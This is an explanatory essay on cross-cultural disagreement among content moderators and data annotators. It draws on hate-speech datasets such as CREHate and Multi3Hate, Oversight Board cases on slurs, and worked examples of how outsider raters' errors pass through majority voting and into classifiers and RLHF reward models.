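# Annotators judging content from cultures and languages other than their own

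## Who rates whose words, and how the ratings are used

Social media companies and AI developers pay large numbers of people to judge text. A content moderator decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules. An annotator, or rater, follows written instructions to label, score or compare texts, and a developer then trains an AI system on the results. The rater often lives in a different country from the writer and may not know the dialect, slurs or political disputes in the text. Such a rater is an outsider to the text, while an insider belongs to the language community, culture or country it comes from.

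Annotators from different countries can judge the same post differently even when they all read English. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) collected a post from Australian sources that reads in part "The special treatment is for real abbos only". "Abbo" is a slur for Aboriginal Australians. They asked five people in each of five countries whether the post was hate speech. Majorities in Australia, Britain and South Africa said it was, while majorities in the United States and Singapore said it was not. A platform that sent this post to an American moderator would quite likely leave it up.

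Insiders are sometimes less strict than outsiders. In the same dataset, CREHate, a Singaporean post complains that Malays are "holier than thou". Majorities in Australia, Britain and South Africa called it hate speech, but the majority in Singapore did not.

### From guidelines to a label

Moderation and annotation follow much the same process. A client, such as a platform, an AI laboratory or a university group, provides guidelines, the rules and examples that raters must apply. A small group of researchers or practitioners usually writes them, and *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) notes that these instructions carry so much authority that people accept them as indisputable.

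An outsourcing firm then hires the raters. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study of moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, found that four such firms dominated the market: Teleperformance, Majorel (which Teleperformance later bought), Sama and Concentrix. The rules their moderators apply often originate in American law and norms. Moderators told the researchers they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 30 to 40 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift.

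According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the buyer and vendor in a contract for AI training data first agree on long instructions full of corner cases and priorities. The data then arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and the buyer uses the first weeks to calibrate the work. Calibration brings raters closer to the buyer's reading of the instructions, which improves the ratings only if that reading suits the text. Pay also pushes raters towards the buyer's view. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, describes workers in poorer countries who fear that they won't be paid and so guess "what the requester wants", setting aside what they know of their own culture.

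The two jobs also overlap. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* that platforms train automatic detectors on datasets of moderators' decisions, and Elswah and colleagues found moderators increasingly doing plain annotation work to train filters and language models. Sama, which has its headquarters in San Francisco and a large office in Nairobi, has done both jobs. Hellerstein (2023) reported in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that Sama once supplied most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, and Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, lists Meta and OpenAI among the companies that have contracted with it.

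A moderator's decision can take effect on its own, but people who build datasets usually collect several labels for each text and merge them by majority vote. For *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2025), three computer science students per language, all native speakers, labelled 10,193 tweets in English, Urdu and Spanish, and two votes out of three settled each label. The students worked from a single guideline in three translations and trained together on points such as how insulting the Urdu word for "dog" is. Majority voting treats a dissenting annotator as mistaken, which is sensible if she was careless but harmful if she was the only one of the three who knew the word.

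Before relying on merged labels, researchers check inter-annotator agreement, which is how often raters give the same answer. Raw percentages overstate reliability when one label is rare. If two raters each mark one post in ten as hateful at random, they will still agree on 82% of posts, because both will say "no" on 81% and "yes" on 1%. Measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two raters who agreed on 91% of posts in this example would score 0.5.

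Within single countries, Lee and colleagues found alphas from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. These are low, but they match or exceed the scores in earlier work on toxic language, a subject on which people often disagree. Even a high alpha would show only that the raters were consistent, since five people who don't know the slur "abbo" can agree perfectly about a post that contains it.

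### From labels to a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, here "hate" and "not hate". It learns from a table of labeled texts. In the CREHate file on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, each row has a post and five country columns, each marked 1 for hate or 0 for not hate. One post calls the crisis in Syria fake and asks for prayers for Chicago instead. It has a 0 in the American column and a 1 in the other four.

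Training works through such a table row by row:

1. The classifier takes in the text and puts out a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that the label is "hate".
2. The training program compares the estimate with the label.
3. It then adjusts the classifier's internal settings slightly, so that the same text would now get an estimate closer to the label.

After many thousands of these adjustments, the classifier can score posts that no rater has seen, and the platform picks a threshold above which it deletes a post or sends it to a moderator. The classifier learns to pass the Chicago post if the developer trains it on the American column, and to flag the same post if the developer uses the British column. The developer also tests the classifier on rows kept out of training, but the same raters usually labelled those rows too, so a misunderstanding they all share will not lower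 the test score.

### From comparisons to an assistant

Chatbots learn from human judgments by a longer route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert sets it out in three steps. The developer first trains a language model to answer questions at all. Next, raters supply preference data: they see a prompt with two or more answers and mark which is better. On these records the developer trains a reward model, typically a copy of the language model altered so that it gives each answer a single score. In the common version of the method, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers translate into a probability that a rater prefers A:

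$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training shifts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the raters made.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the language model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. The reward model replaces the raters in this step for every topic and language the developer includes, whether or not raters compared answers for that topic or language.

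A machine wrote the answers being rated, so a rater is an outsider when their culture differs from that of the user who will read the answer. Raters also disagree more than one might expect. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) gives agreement rates of 76% for OpenAI's annotators, about half of them Filipino or Bangladeshi, and 63% for Anthropic's. If raters choosing between two answers would agree 50% of the time by chance, those rates correspond to chance-corrected scores of roughly 0.5 and 0.26.

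AI models now do part of the rating. Lambert writes that machine-made preference data is about as good as human data in academic tests, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026), a study of online hate in Singapore, calls language models a default instrument for labelling posts. It also found that the models give different estimates of how much hate there is, and that English-centred models do worse in other languages.

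### How a rater can be foreign to a text

Language is the most obvious gap between annotators and the content they judge. Some of the Tamil moderators in Elswah and colleagues' study reviewed posts machine-translated into English without being told the original language.

Dialect is easier to overlook because the rater nominally speaks the language. Platforms assign posts from the Gulf to Tunisian moderators because both are Arabic. Even matching raters to content by country can be too broad. When the annotators of *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors in Southeast Asia, discussed their Indonesian examples, some wording that seemed too formal in Jakarta seemed fine in Surabaya.

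A rater may also know every word and miss the reference. One CREHate joke asks why "they" planted trees in Harlem and answers that it was for free public transit. Understanding it requires knowing that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York and recognising the old racist comparison of Black people with monkeys. Most South African raters did not rate the joke as hateful, while majorities in the other four countries did.

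The effect of political position is less clear. Another post in the dataset calls the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a South African political party, a terrorist organisation. The South African raters were the only group whose majority called the post hate speech. The others may never have heard of the EFF, or they may have assumed it was a party and thought that abuse of parties is acceptable. The labels are not enough to tell which. South African raters also know the dispute but may well favour one side.

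Raters who understand a text equally well can still disagree because their social norms differ. TikTok's moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but keep the same video if it came from Tunisia. A moderator who applied her own standard of modesty to both would get one of them wrong under the company's rules.

Finally, raters may know the culture but have to apply guidelines written elsewhere. Tamil users complained that platforms left caste-based harassment up because the American rules did not list caste among the grounds of attack. Former Quechua moderators worked with a policy translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. It contained offensive terms that meant nothing in Quechua and omitted harmful Quechua words with no Spanish equivalent, so the moderators had no violation to enforce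 even when they understood that a post was harmful.

### Why the work crosses borders

Money explains much of who rates whose words. Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, offers up to $5.50 an hour for training AI models in its advertisement *Tamil (India) Freelance Writer*. Scale AI's *Bengali language Expert* (2026) offers up to $7.50 for work with Outlier, and Outlier's *Fluent in Malay?* offers speakers in Malaysia up to $11. Outlier advertises an average of $25 for English speakers in the United States, and since the other figures are maximums, the gap in average pay is probably wider. Pidoux and colleagues write that firms choose locations for historical ties, such as those between France and Madagascar, as well as for labour costs. They counted 17 major firms doing data work across 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for clients in North America and Europe.

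Applicants in the Kiswahili case also had to pass an English test, so that they could read the policies and moderate English posts. East African moderators therefore review content from the United States, Britain and Canada as well as from their own region. Outsourcing firms in Kenya mostly hire Kenyans to avoid visa paperwork, so Kenyans moderate most Kiswahili content, including what Tanzanians write. For small languages, there may be few people to hire, or companies may have barely tried to hire them. One large platform brought in speakers of indigenous languages to moderate Quechua content only a few years ago.

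People in rich countries also judge content from poor ones. A policy lead in the United States told Elswah and colleagues that their team thought about tailoring enforcement for Tamil only in a crisis or under government pressure, and relied on machine translation when language was an issue. In research, the raters' origin is often unknown. Of the seven earlier hate-speech datasets that Lee and colleagues compared with their own, six give no country for their annotators.

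Some clients match raters to the texts they judge. The nine annotators of *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, each came from the country whose comments they labelled, and Scale AI's *AI English Writing Evaluator (South Africa)* advertisement asks for writers who know the nuances of South African English. But clients who pay for matched raters may not get them. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade rater accounts registered in Europe and North America, which pay better. A man in Nairobi showed them evidence that he had worked through an Italian account, using a connection that made him appear to be in Italy. Outlier answered that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts, but it did not say whether it could be certain that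 the person who signs up also does the rating.

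## What counts as a wrong rating, and how it passes into a trained model

A rating can only be wrong relative to a standard. Annotation projects use three: what the author meant, how the text affects its readers, and what the written rule says. The choice of standard matters a good deal for reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the insulted group have adopted for themselves, but hardly at all for ordinary threats or greetings.

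In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic words used against effeminate men, including "zamel". Meta, which owns Instagram, took the post down, and the user appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) reports that the user had suffered abuse with one of these words and wrote in the caption that the aim was to reclaim their power. The post is harmless if judged by intent, but its effect depends on the reader, since organisations that the Board consulted warned that some audiences may still hear a slur whatever the speaker intends. Meta applies a third standard. It had "zamel" on its list of banned slurs, but it allows people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way if they make their intent clear. The same pictures without the caption could have broken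 the rule, even though the user's intent would have been the same.

The Board found that the exception covered the post and that removing it was a clear error. Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, had reviewed the post, and three had found a violation. Meta could not say why, because it does not require moderators to record their reasons. Fluency may not have been enough to judge the post correctly. After the Board took the case, Meta dropped "zamel" from its general Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, so it no longer treats the word as a slur in every Arabic-speaking region.

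Annotators often cannot tell what a writer intended. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) points out that whether a slur does harm often depends on the speaker's social identity, which a reader may be unable to establish. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, addressed this by asking annotators to judge each text twice, first assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and then assuming that the author did not. The 21 annotators, all from the targeted communities, labelled 100 texts for each of three slurs, used against gay people, Black people and women.

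Even these insiders barely agreed. Averaged over all the questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21 for the three slurs. On whether a filter should report a text containing the n-word, alpha was 0.17 when the annotators imagined a Black author and −0.06, slightly worse than chance, when they imagined someone else. Each slur had only a handful of annotators, recruited through AI research groups, so the exact figures mean little. But anyone who uses "the effect on the community" as a standard will have to say which members of the community they mean.

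### Asking for a view or asking for a rule

Dataset designers choose between these standards, or fail to, when they write the question that raters will answer. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which asks raters for their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply the guidelines whether or not they agree. Someone studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while a company training a filter to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. The paper argues that most datasets have aimed at neither, so their labels represent neither a range of opinion nor a consistent rule.

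They ran an experiment to show the contrast. Sixty annotators, split at random into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts:

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

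Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance. The last row is the most worrying because those raters had a definition to apply, yet agreed no more than the raters who gave their personal feelings. A short definition evidently leaves most of the judgement to the rater.

When annotators disagree on descriptive labels, they may hold different beliefs or one of them may have slipped, and the labels alone won't show which. Disagreement on prescriptive labels always means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines themselves are at fault. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, describe a fault in the guidelines. They had women from the regions concerned label posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili for online violence against women. When they discussed the early disagreements, they found that the guidelines didn't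 cover posts that insult men with slurs for women. They decided that such posts are "gendered" but in most cases not violence against women, rewrote the guidelines, and had the earlier posts labelled again. In the finished dataset, agreement on whether a post is gendered still ranged from an alpha of 0.40 in Arabic to 0.66 in French.

*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) argues that the choice between descriptive and prescriptive annotation largely settles whom to hire. Descriptive work benefits from insiders, while outsiders can do prescriptive work because a strict codebook leaves little room for their own experience. That seems only partly right. A codebook can stop raters from applying their own norms, but they can't learn from it that a word is a slur unless its writers knew the word and included it.

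### Misreading, disagreeing, and following a bad rule

The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes a Facebook comment from Ecuador that called a friend "my cholo". People in several Latin American countries have used "cholo" as an insult for poorer people of Indigenous or mixed descent, but Ecuadorians often use it affectionately too. Meta removed the comment and later accepted that this was a mistake. The decision does not explain how the mistake happened, and a moderator could have made it in any of three ways.

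She might not have known the affectionate sense. That would be a comprehension error, a wrong rating by someone who did not understand the text or what it refers to. Or she might have understood the comment but believed that nobody should use a word with that history. Her rating would then reflect a norm difference, meaning that her standards differed from those of the people in the conversation. Or she might have followed a guideline that listed "cholo" as a slur and left out the friendly use. That would be a rule error, where the guideline does not fit the society where moderators apply it.

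Comprehension errors can be corrected, because there is a fact about what the writer meant. The moderator will change her rating once someone explains the word to her. Insiders make these errors too. One tweet in Chance and colleagues' collection said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took it as a reference to Beyoncé, whose album *Lemonade* came out in 2016, and another, from the same community, thought it was nonsense.

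An explanation does not resolve a difference in norms. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier research in which people from eight countries disagreed strongly about how harmful sexually explicit language is, though all of them considered support for mass murder very harmful. In a descriptive project, such differences are the findings. In a prescriptive project, a rater who follows her own standard has broken her instructions, but someone still has to decide whose standard goes into those instructions, and collecting more labels will not settle that question.

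Identifying an error in a rule takes both facts and judgment. In January 2024 Meta added the Kikuyu word "tugeges" to its list of slurs for Swahili-speaking markets, with the meaning "retarded Kikuyu". A year later its software deleted a comment that used the word to mock supporters of a Kenyan politician, and a moderator upheld the deletion on appeal. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* accepts that the software and the reviewers both followed internal guidance. The mistake was in the list. Experts told the Board that Kenyans had come to use the word for anyone who votes out of blind loyalty, whatever their ethnic group, and Meta removed it from the list after the Board began asking questions. How Kenyans used the word was a matter of fact, but whether a word with that range of uses deserves a ban is more a matter of judgment. Kenya's social cohesion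 commission had warned in June 2024 that "tugeges" "demeans and dehumanizes people", but did not call it hate speech.

These remedies depend on knowing which kind of error occurred, and a label alone doesn't show this. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators generally do not record which guideline they used, and proposes that they report it with each label. That would help identify rule errors. To identify comprehension errors, a project could ask raters to paraphrase the text, or could explain the reference to them and have them rate the text again.

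Annotators can also rate content without having an opinion about it. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research into people who answer survey questions without holding a view, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. An outsider comparing two chatbot answers about a festival she has never heard of still has to choose one. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will both pass a consistency check, even though they are answering different questions.

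### People who use the same scale differently

Many projects ask raters for a score instead of a yes or no, such as a number from 1 (harmless) to 7 (extremely hateful). Suppose raters in one country give a post 5 and raters in another give it 3. They may disagree about the post, or they may agree about it and differ only in how readily they use high numbers.

Survey researchers have worked on this for decades. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate these people on the same scale they use for themselves. The researchers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address their concerns. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently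 voted a ruling party out of office. Everyone also rated five imaginary people without clean drinking water, ranging from Alison, whose candidate was about to win on that issue, to Moses, who could not vote and "suffers in silence". Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents rated themselves lower than Moses. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the vignettes, the Mexican respondents ranked higher than the Chinese.

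A survey on eyesight in Slovakia and China also tested the method against an eye chart. The raw answers showed no significant difference between the countries, but the eye chart showed clearly worse vision in China, and so did the answers after correction with vignettes.

An annotation project could borrow the idea by having everyone score two anchor posts along with the rest, say a mild personal insult and an open threat. King and colleagues give a simplified formula that shows how the correction works. If a rater scores the mild anchor $z_1$, the severe anchor $z_2$ and the post in question $y$, the corrected score is

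$$\frac{y - z_1}{z_2 - z_1}$$

This puts the mild anchor at 0 and the severe one at 1 for every rater. With invented numbers:

| Rater | Mild insult | Open threat | Post in question | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amal | 3 | 7 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Chitra | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0.75 |

Amal and Ben hold the same opinion and use the scale differently. Chitra really does think the post is worse.

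The correction assumes that raters use the scale in the same way for the anchors as for everything else, and that they all understand the anchors alike. The second assumption can easily fail. King and colleagues considered measuring health with a description of someone who can run 20 kilometres, but some people in sub-Saharan Africa who tried out the questions thought that anyone who wanted to run so far must be peculiar, or even mentally ill. An anchor post built around a slur that half the raters don't know would fail for the same reason. Anchors also can't correct a misreading of the post being rated. If Ben misses the slur in it, his corrected score will be low and will look exactly like a lenient opinion.

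Some differences in scores are noise. For *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), native English speakers in the United States rated how positive or negative various terms were, from −4 to 4, and rated 180 of the terms again minutes or days later. Where a worker's two answers differed, the average gap was 1.27 points, even though no cultural distance was involved. The study recommends having people pick the best and worst of a few items instead of scoring each one. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) uses raters' written reasons to turn coarse category labels into scores from 0 to 100, so the same label can get different scores when raters chose it for different reasons. Written reasons also help when raters are outsiders, since a single sentence will often reveal that someone has misread the text.

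### Five votes on a coded slur

Asking raters to choose between "hateful" and "not hateful" avoids the problem of scales. Taking a majority vote can correct the remaining errors if each rater is right often enough.

Take a post that is hateful because of a coded slur, and five insiders who label it independently, each with an 80% chance of getting it right. The majority is right when at least three of them are. If each rater is right with probability $p$, the chance of that is

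$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

For $p = 0.8$ the terms for three, four and five correct raters are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 94%. Now take five outsiders, each with a 40% chance of recognising the slur, who label the post harmless when they don't. The terms are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the majority is right only 32% of the time, less often than a single outsider. Hiring more of them makes things worse:

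| Raters per post | Majority of insiders right | Majority of outsiders right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% |
| 11 | 99% | 25% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15% |

Voting moves the result towards the typical rater's view, so it improves accuracy when raters are right more than half the time and reduces it when they are right less often than that. A mixed panel of three insiders and two outsiders reaches the right answer 77% of the time, slightly less often than one insider working alone.

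The usual quality check, agreement between annotators, can miss these errors. Suppose that of 1,000 posts, 100 are openly hateful, 100 are hateful through a coded slur, and 800 are harmless. Two outsiders who both miss every coded slur and get everything else right will agree on all 1,000 posts, so their kappa is 1 even though they found only half of the hateful posts. If an insider who labels every post correctly replaces one of them, agreement falls to 90%. Chance alone would produce 74% (both say "hateful" on 2% of posts and "not hateful" on 72%), so kappa drops to (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.62. A manager who looked only at agreement would conclude that the insider had made the ratings worse.

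A classifier trained on these labels can miss every post with the coded slur, including the kind that raters caught. Suppose a developer uses majority labels from panels of five outsiders, and about 32% of the posts with the slur are labeled "hateful". If the classifier can use only the slur to judge a post, its best estimate of the probability that the post is labeled "hateful" is 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags none of the posts with the slur. With majority labels from insiders, the estimate is 0.94, and the classifier flags all of them, including posts like the 6% that the insiders' majority got wrong.

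Developers can keep the share of votes instead of the majority label. Bhandari notes that Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, was trained on shares, so a comment that three in ten raters found toxic counted as 0.3. For the coded slur, this would give 0.4 instead of 0.32, which is an improvement but still below the threshold. Shares also can't supply missing context, and Perspective scores only the text. Chance and colleagues compared its scores with the proportion of their annotators who would report each text. For the n-word, the scores were much closer to that proportion when annotators imagined an author who was not Black (an average gap of 0.14) than when they imagined a Black author (0.42).

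The arithmetic for the panels assumes that the post has one correct label, that all members of a group are equally likely to find it, and that they err independently. The last assumption is the weakest, because colleagues attend the same training and tell each other about new slang. At the extreme, if either everyone on a panel knows the word or nobody does, voting changes nothing, and the majority is right 80% of the time for insiders and 40% for outsiders. Real panels probably fall between that extreme and the figures in the table. Researchers who relabelled posts about the war in Tigray have measured how often actual majorities were wrong.

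### What a reward model learns from a mixed pool

Preference data goes through no vote in the simplest case. Each comparison enters the training data separately. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two answers' scores, $r_A - r_B$, determines the probability that a rater prefers A. If many raters compare the same two answers and a share $q$ of them choose A, the best fit is the gap at which the formula gives exactly $q$. Solving for the gap gives

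$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Suppose 80% of insiders prefer A but only 30% of outsiders do, perhaps because B contains a phrase insiders find insulting. With no outsiders in the pool, the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or 1.39. If outsiders make up a fraction $f$ of the pool, the share choosing A is $0.8(1-f) + 0.3f = 0.8 - 0.5f$. When half the pool are outsiders, that share is 55% and the gap shrinks to 0.20. At 60% outsiders the gap is zero, and above 60% the reward model scores B higher than A.

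Outsiders who guess because they can't tell which answer is better will choose A half the time. The share of all annotators choosing A is then $0.8 - 0.3f$, which stays above one half as long as any insiders remain.

| Outsiders in the pool | Gap if 30% of outsiders prefer A | Gap if outsiders guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.49 |
| 80% | −0.41 | 0.24 |
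| 100% | −0.85 | 0 |

Guessing therefore weakens the insiders' preference without reversing it, and a developer can make up for some of the loss by collecting more comparisons. When outsiders lean towards B, more comparisons only reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model. The smaller gap caused by guessing still does harm, because the language model is trained on the total score. An advantage of 0.20 for avoiding an insult can easily be outweighed by another feature that raters liked, such as length.

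Taking a majority vote before training would exaggerate these gaps. If the developer collected five votes on each comparison and kept only the majority choice, a pool of insiders would produce a gap of about 2.8 instead of 1.39, and a pool of outsiders about −1.6 instead of −0.85.

This example assumes that the raters are a random draw from the pool, that each comparison counts equally, that the reward model receives no information about who made each comparison, and that the model can fit this pair exactly. In practice, most pairs appear only once in a reward model's training data, and the model has to generalise from similar ones. An insult that outsiders overlooked in one set of answers can therefore affect scores on prompts that no outsider rated. Measuring how much insiders and outsiders disagree requires studies of actual preference data.

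The formula also gives the same result whatever the raters' reasons for choosing B. If outsiders chose it because they missed the insult, 0.20 is too small, and better-informed raters would restore the gap. If they understood the phrase and didn't mind it, 0.20 is an accurate average of two groups with different norms. That average might suit an assistant whose users come equally from both groups, though the assistant would hardly avoid a phrase that most of the insiders object to.

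## Experiments that give the same text to raters in several countries

When people in several countries rate the same posts, differences between their labels must come from the raters or from how researchers recruited and instructed them. CREHate, the source of the "abbo" and Harlem examples, is one such experiment, with 1,580 English posts. Lee and colleagues took 980 from an older, mostly American collection. They gathered another 150 from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa by searching Reddit and YouTube for groups and insults that local people had named.

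The 1,061 raters came from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. All were nationals and residents of their country and had spent most of their lives there. Five raters from each country judged each post, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of posts. Four of the five agreed on another 25.5%, and the rest split three to two. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

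### How much disagreement nationality adds

Two panels of five raters will disagree about some posts even if all the raters come from the same place. To measure this baseline, Lee and colleagues randomly drew two panels for each post from the 25 raters, regardless of nationality, and compared the panels' majority labels. Over 100,000 repetitions, these mixed panels disagreed on an average of about 19% of posts, while national panels disagreed on about 21%.

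That gap is small but statistically clear. Agreement between mixed panels had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points across repetitions, and the national average is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mixed-panel average. The standard deviation is this small because each repetition averages over 1,580 posts. With 300 posts, it would be nearly two points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

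Pairs of countries also varied around this average. Australia and Britain agreed more often than mixed panels did, while Singapore and South Africa agreed seven percentage points less often. Mixed panels are an imperfect baseline, because their members also come from different countries. Two panels from the same country would be a cleaner comparison, but CREHate has only five raters per country for each post. Such panels might well agree on more than 81% of posts, so two in a hundred is probably a low estimate of the disagreement that nationality adds.

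Lee and colleagues also found that countries further apart on an index of cultural distance agreed less often (r = −0.66, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This suggests that culture matters, but the evidence is weaker than the coefficient implies, because the correlation mostly reflects Singapore's unusual labels. The four pairs that include Singapore have distances between 2.2 and 3.8, while the other six pairs are all below 0.5. South Africa is the closest of the other four countries to Singapore on the index, yet it agreed with Singapore least.

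Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, repeated the experiment with memes in five languages. They collected 300 memes with English captions, machine-translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had two native speakers check each translation. At least five people in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then judged every meme in their own language.

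| | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,580 English posts | 300 memes in five languages |
| All five countries agree | 56.2% | 44% |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Average agreement between mixed panels | 81% | 79% |
| Highest pair | Australia and Britain, 83.7% | United States and Germany, 78% |
| Lowest pair | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | United States and India, 67% |

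Here national panels fall five points short of mixed ones. This may be because the countries are more varied than CREHate's, but the captions also differed by country, and even a good translation can make an insult milder or harsher. The same doubt applies to a larger comparison in *XDecideBench* (2026), between the English labels for 200 items and the labels for 37 other language versions. On a five-level toxicity scale, the other versions' labels matched the English label exactly 45.7% of the time, from 23% for Slovak to 58% for Brazilian Portuguese. About one label in six was at least two levels away. Each version had only three raters of its own, so some of the disagreement must be due to chance.

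Raters in different countries disagree less on some tasks. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, asked raters in India and Nigeria which of two stories was closer to a third, and the raters agreed on 86 of 100 comparisons.

Agreement also depends on which posts are chosen. To select CREHate's local posts, Lee and colleagues had two people from the country label each candidate, then kept equal numbers that neither, one or both had called hateful. The two labellers had therefore disagreed on a third of the selected posts. Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019), in *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, analysed 5,665 ratings of social media comments and found that people agree more at the ends of a hate scale than in the middle. Raters would probably agree far more often on a platform's ordinary traffic, most of which is plainly harmless.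 None of the percentages above estimates how often a foreign moderator's decision would differ from a local one's.

### What the countries disagree about

Local references seem to increase disagreement. Pairs of countries agreed on 80.5% of the posts in CREHate's older collection but only 76.2% of those gathered country by country. Two of the researchers classified the likely reason for disagreement in 400 of the 692 disputed posts. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by personal bias, swearing and missing background.

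Disagreement over a sarcastic post could come from a comprehension error or a difference in norms. In one post the researchers put in the sarcasm category, "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?", a rater might miss the mockery, or might see it and think it too mild to count as hate. The researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement from the posts without asking the raters, and they assigned "personal bias" to posts on divisive topics because bias seemed likely there. Their classification is therefore better evidence of which posts raters disagree about than of why they disagree.

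Raters could also answer "I don't know", which is a more direct sign of missing knowledge. Australians gave this answer about 14% of the time on South African posts but 5% of the time on Australian posts. South Africans gave it about 4% of the time on posts from their own country. Raters probably lacked knowledge more often than these figures suggest, because the instructions encouraged them to choose a label anyway and warned that repeated "I don't know" answers could get their work rejected.

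Bui and colleagues asked seven Hindi–English bilinguals, each born in India or the United States and living in the other country, to explain in their own words why the two panels might have disagreed about a meme. Of their explanations, 53.6% concerned sensitivity about minorities or social norms and values, and 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes that do not exist in one of the countries. Another 5.2% concerned language errors, and the remaining tenth concerned ambiguous cases. If these explanations are right, differences in norms were more common than gaps in knowledge, but the seven bilinguals were guessing at what others had thought.

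One meme has the caption "just in time for new year in cologne". Only the German panel called it hateful, probably because the other panels didn't know what the caption referred to. On New Year's Eve 2015, Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a bitter argument about refugees followed.

Norms are a more likely explanation for the disagreement over memes about transgender people. Pairs of countries agreed on only 61% of these memes, compared with 78% of those about religion, and the American and Chinese panels agreed on 42%. Transgender people were one of 15 topics in a set of 300 memes, so the exact figures rest on few examples.

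### Stricter regions and moral values

Raters in some countries also object to more of the content overall than raters in others. In Multi3Hate, the American panel called 51% of the memes hateful, the Mexican 55%, the German 59%, the Indian 60% and the Chinese 63%.

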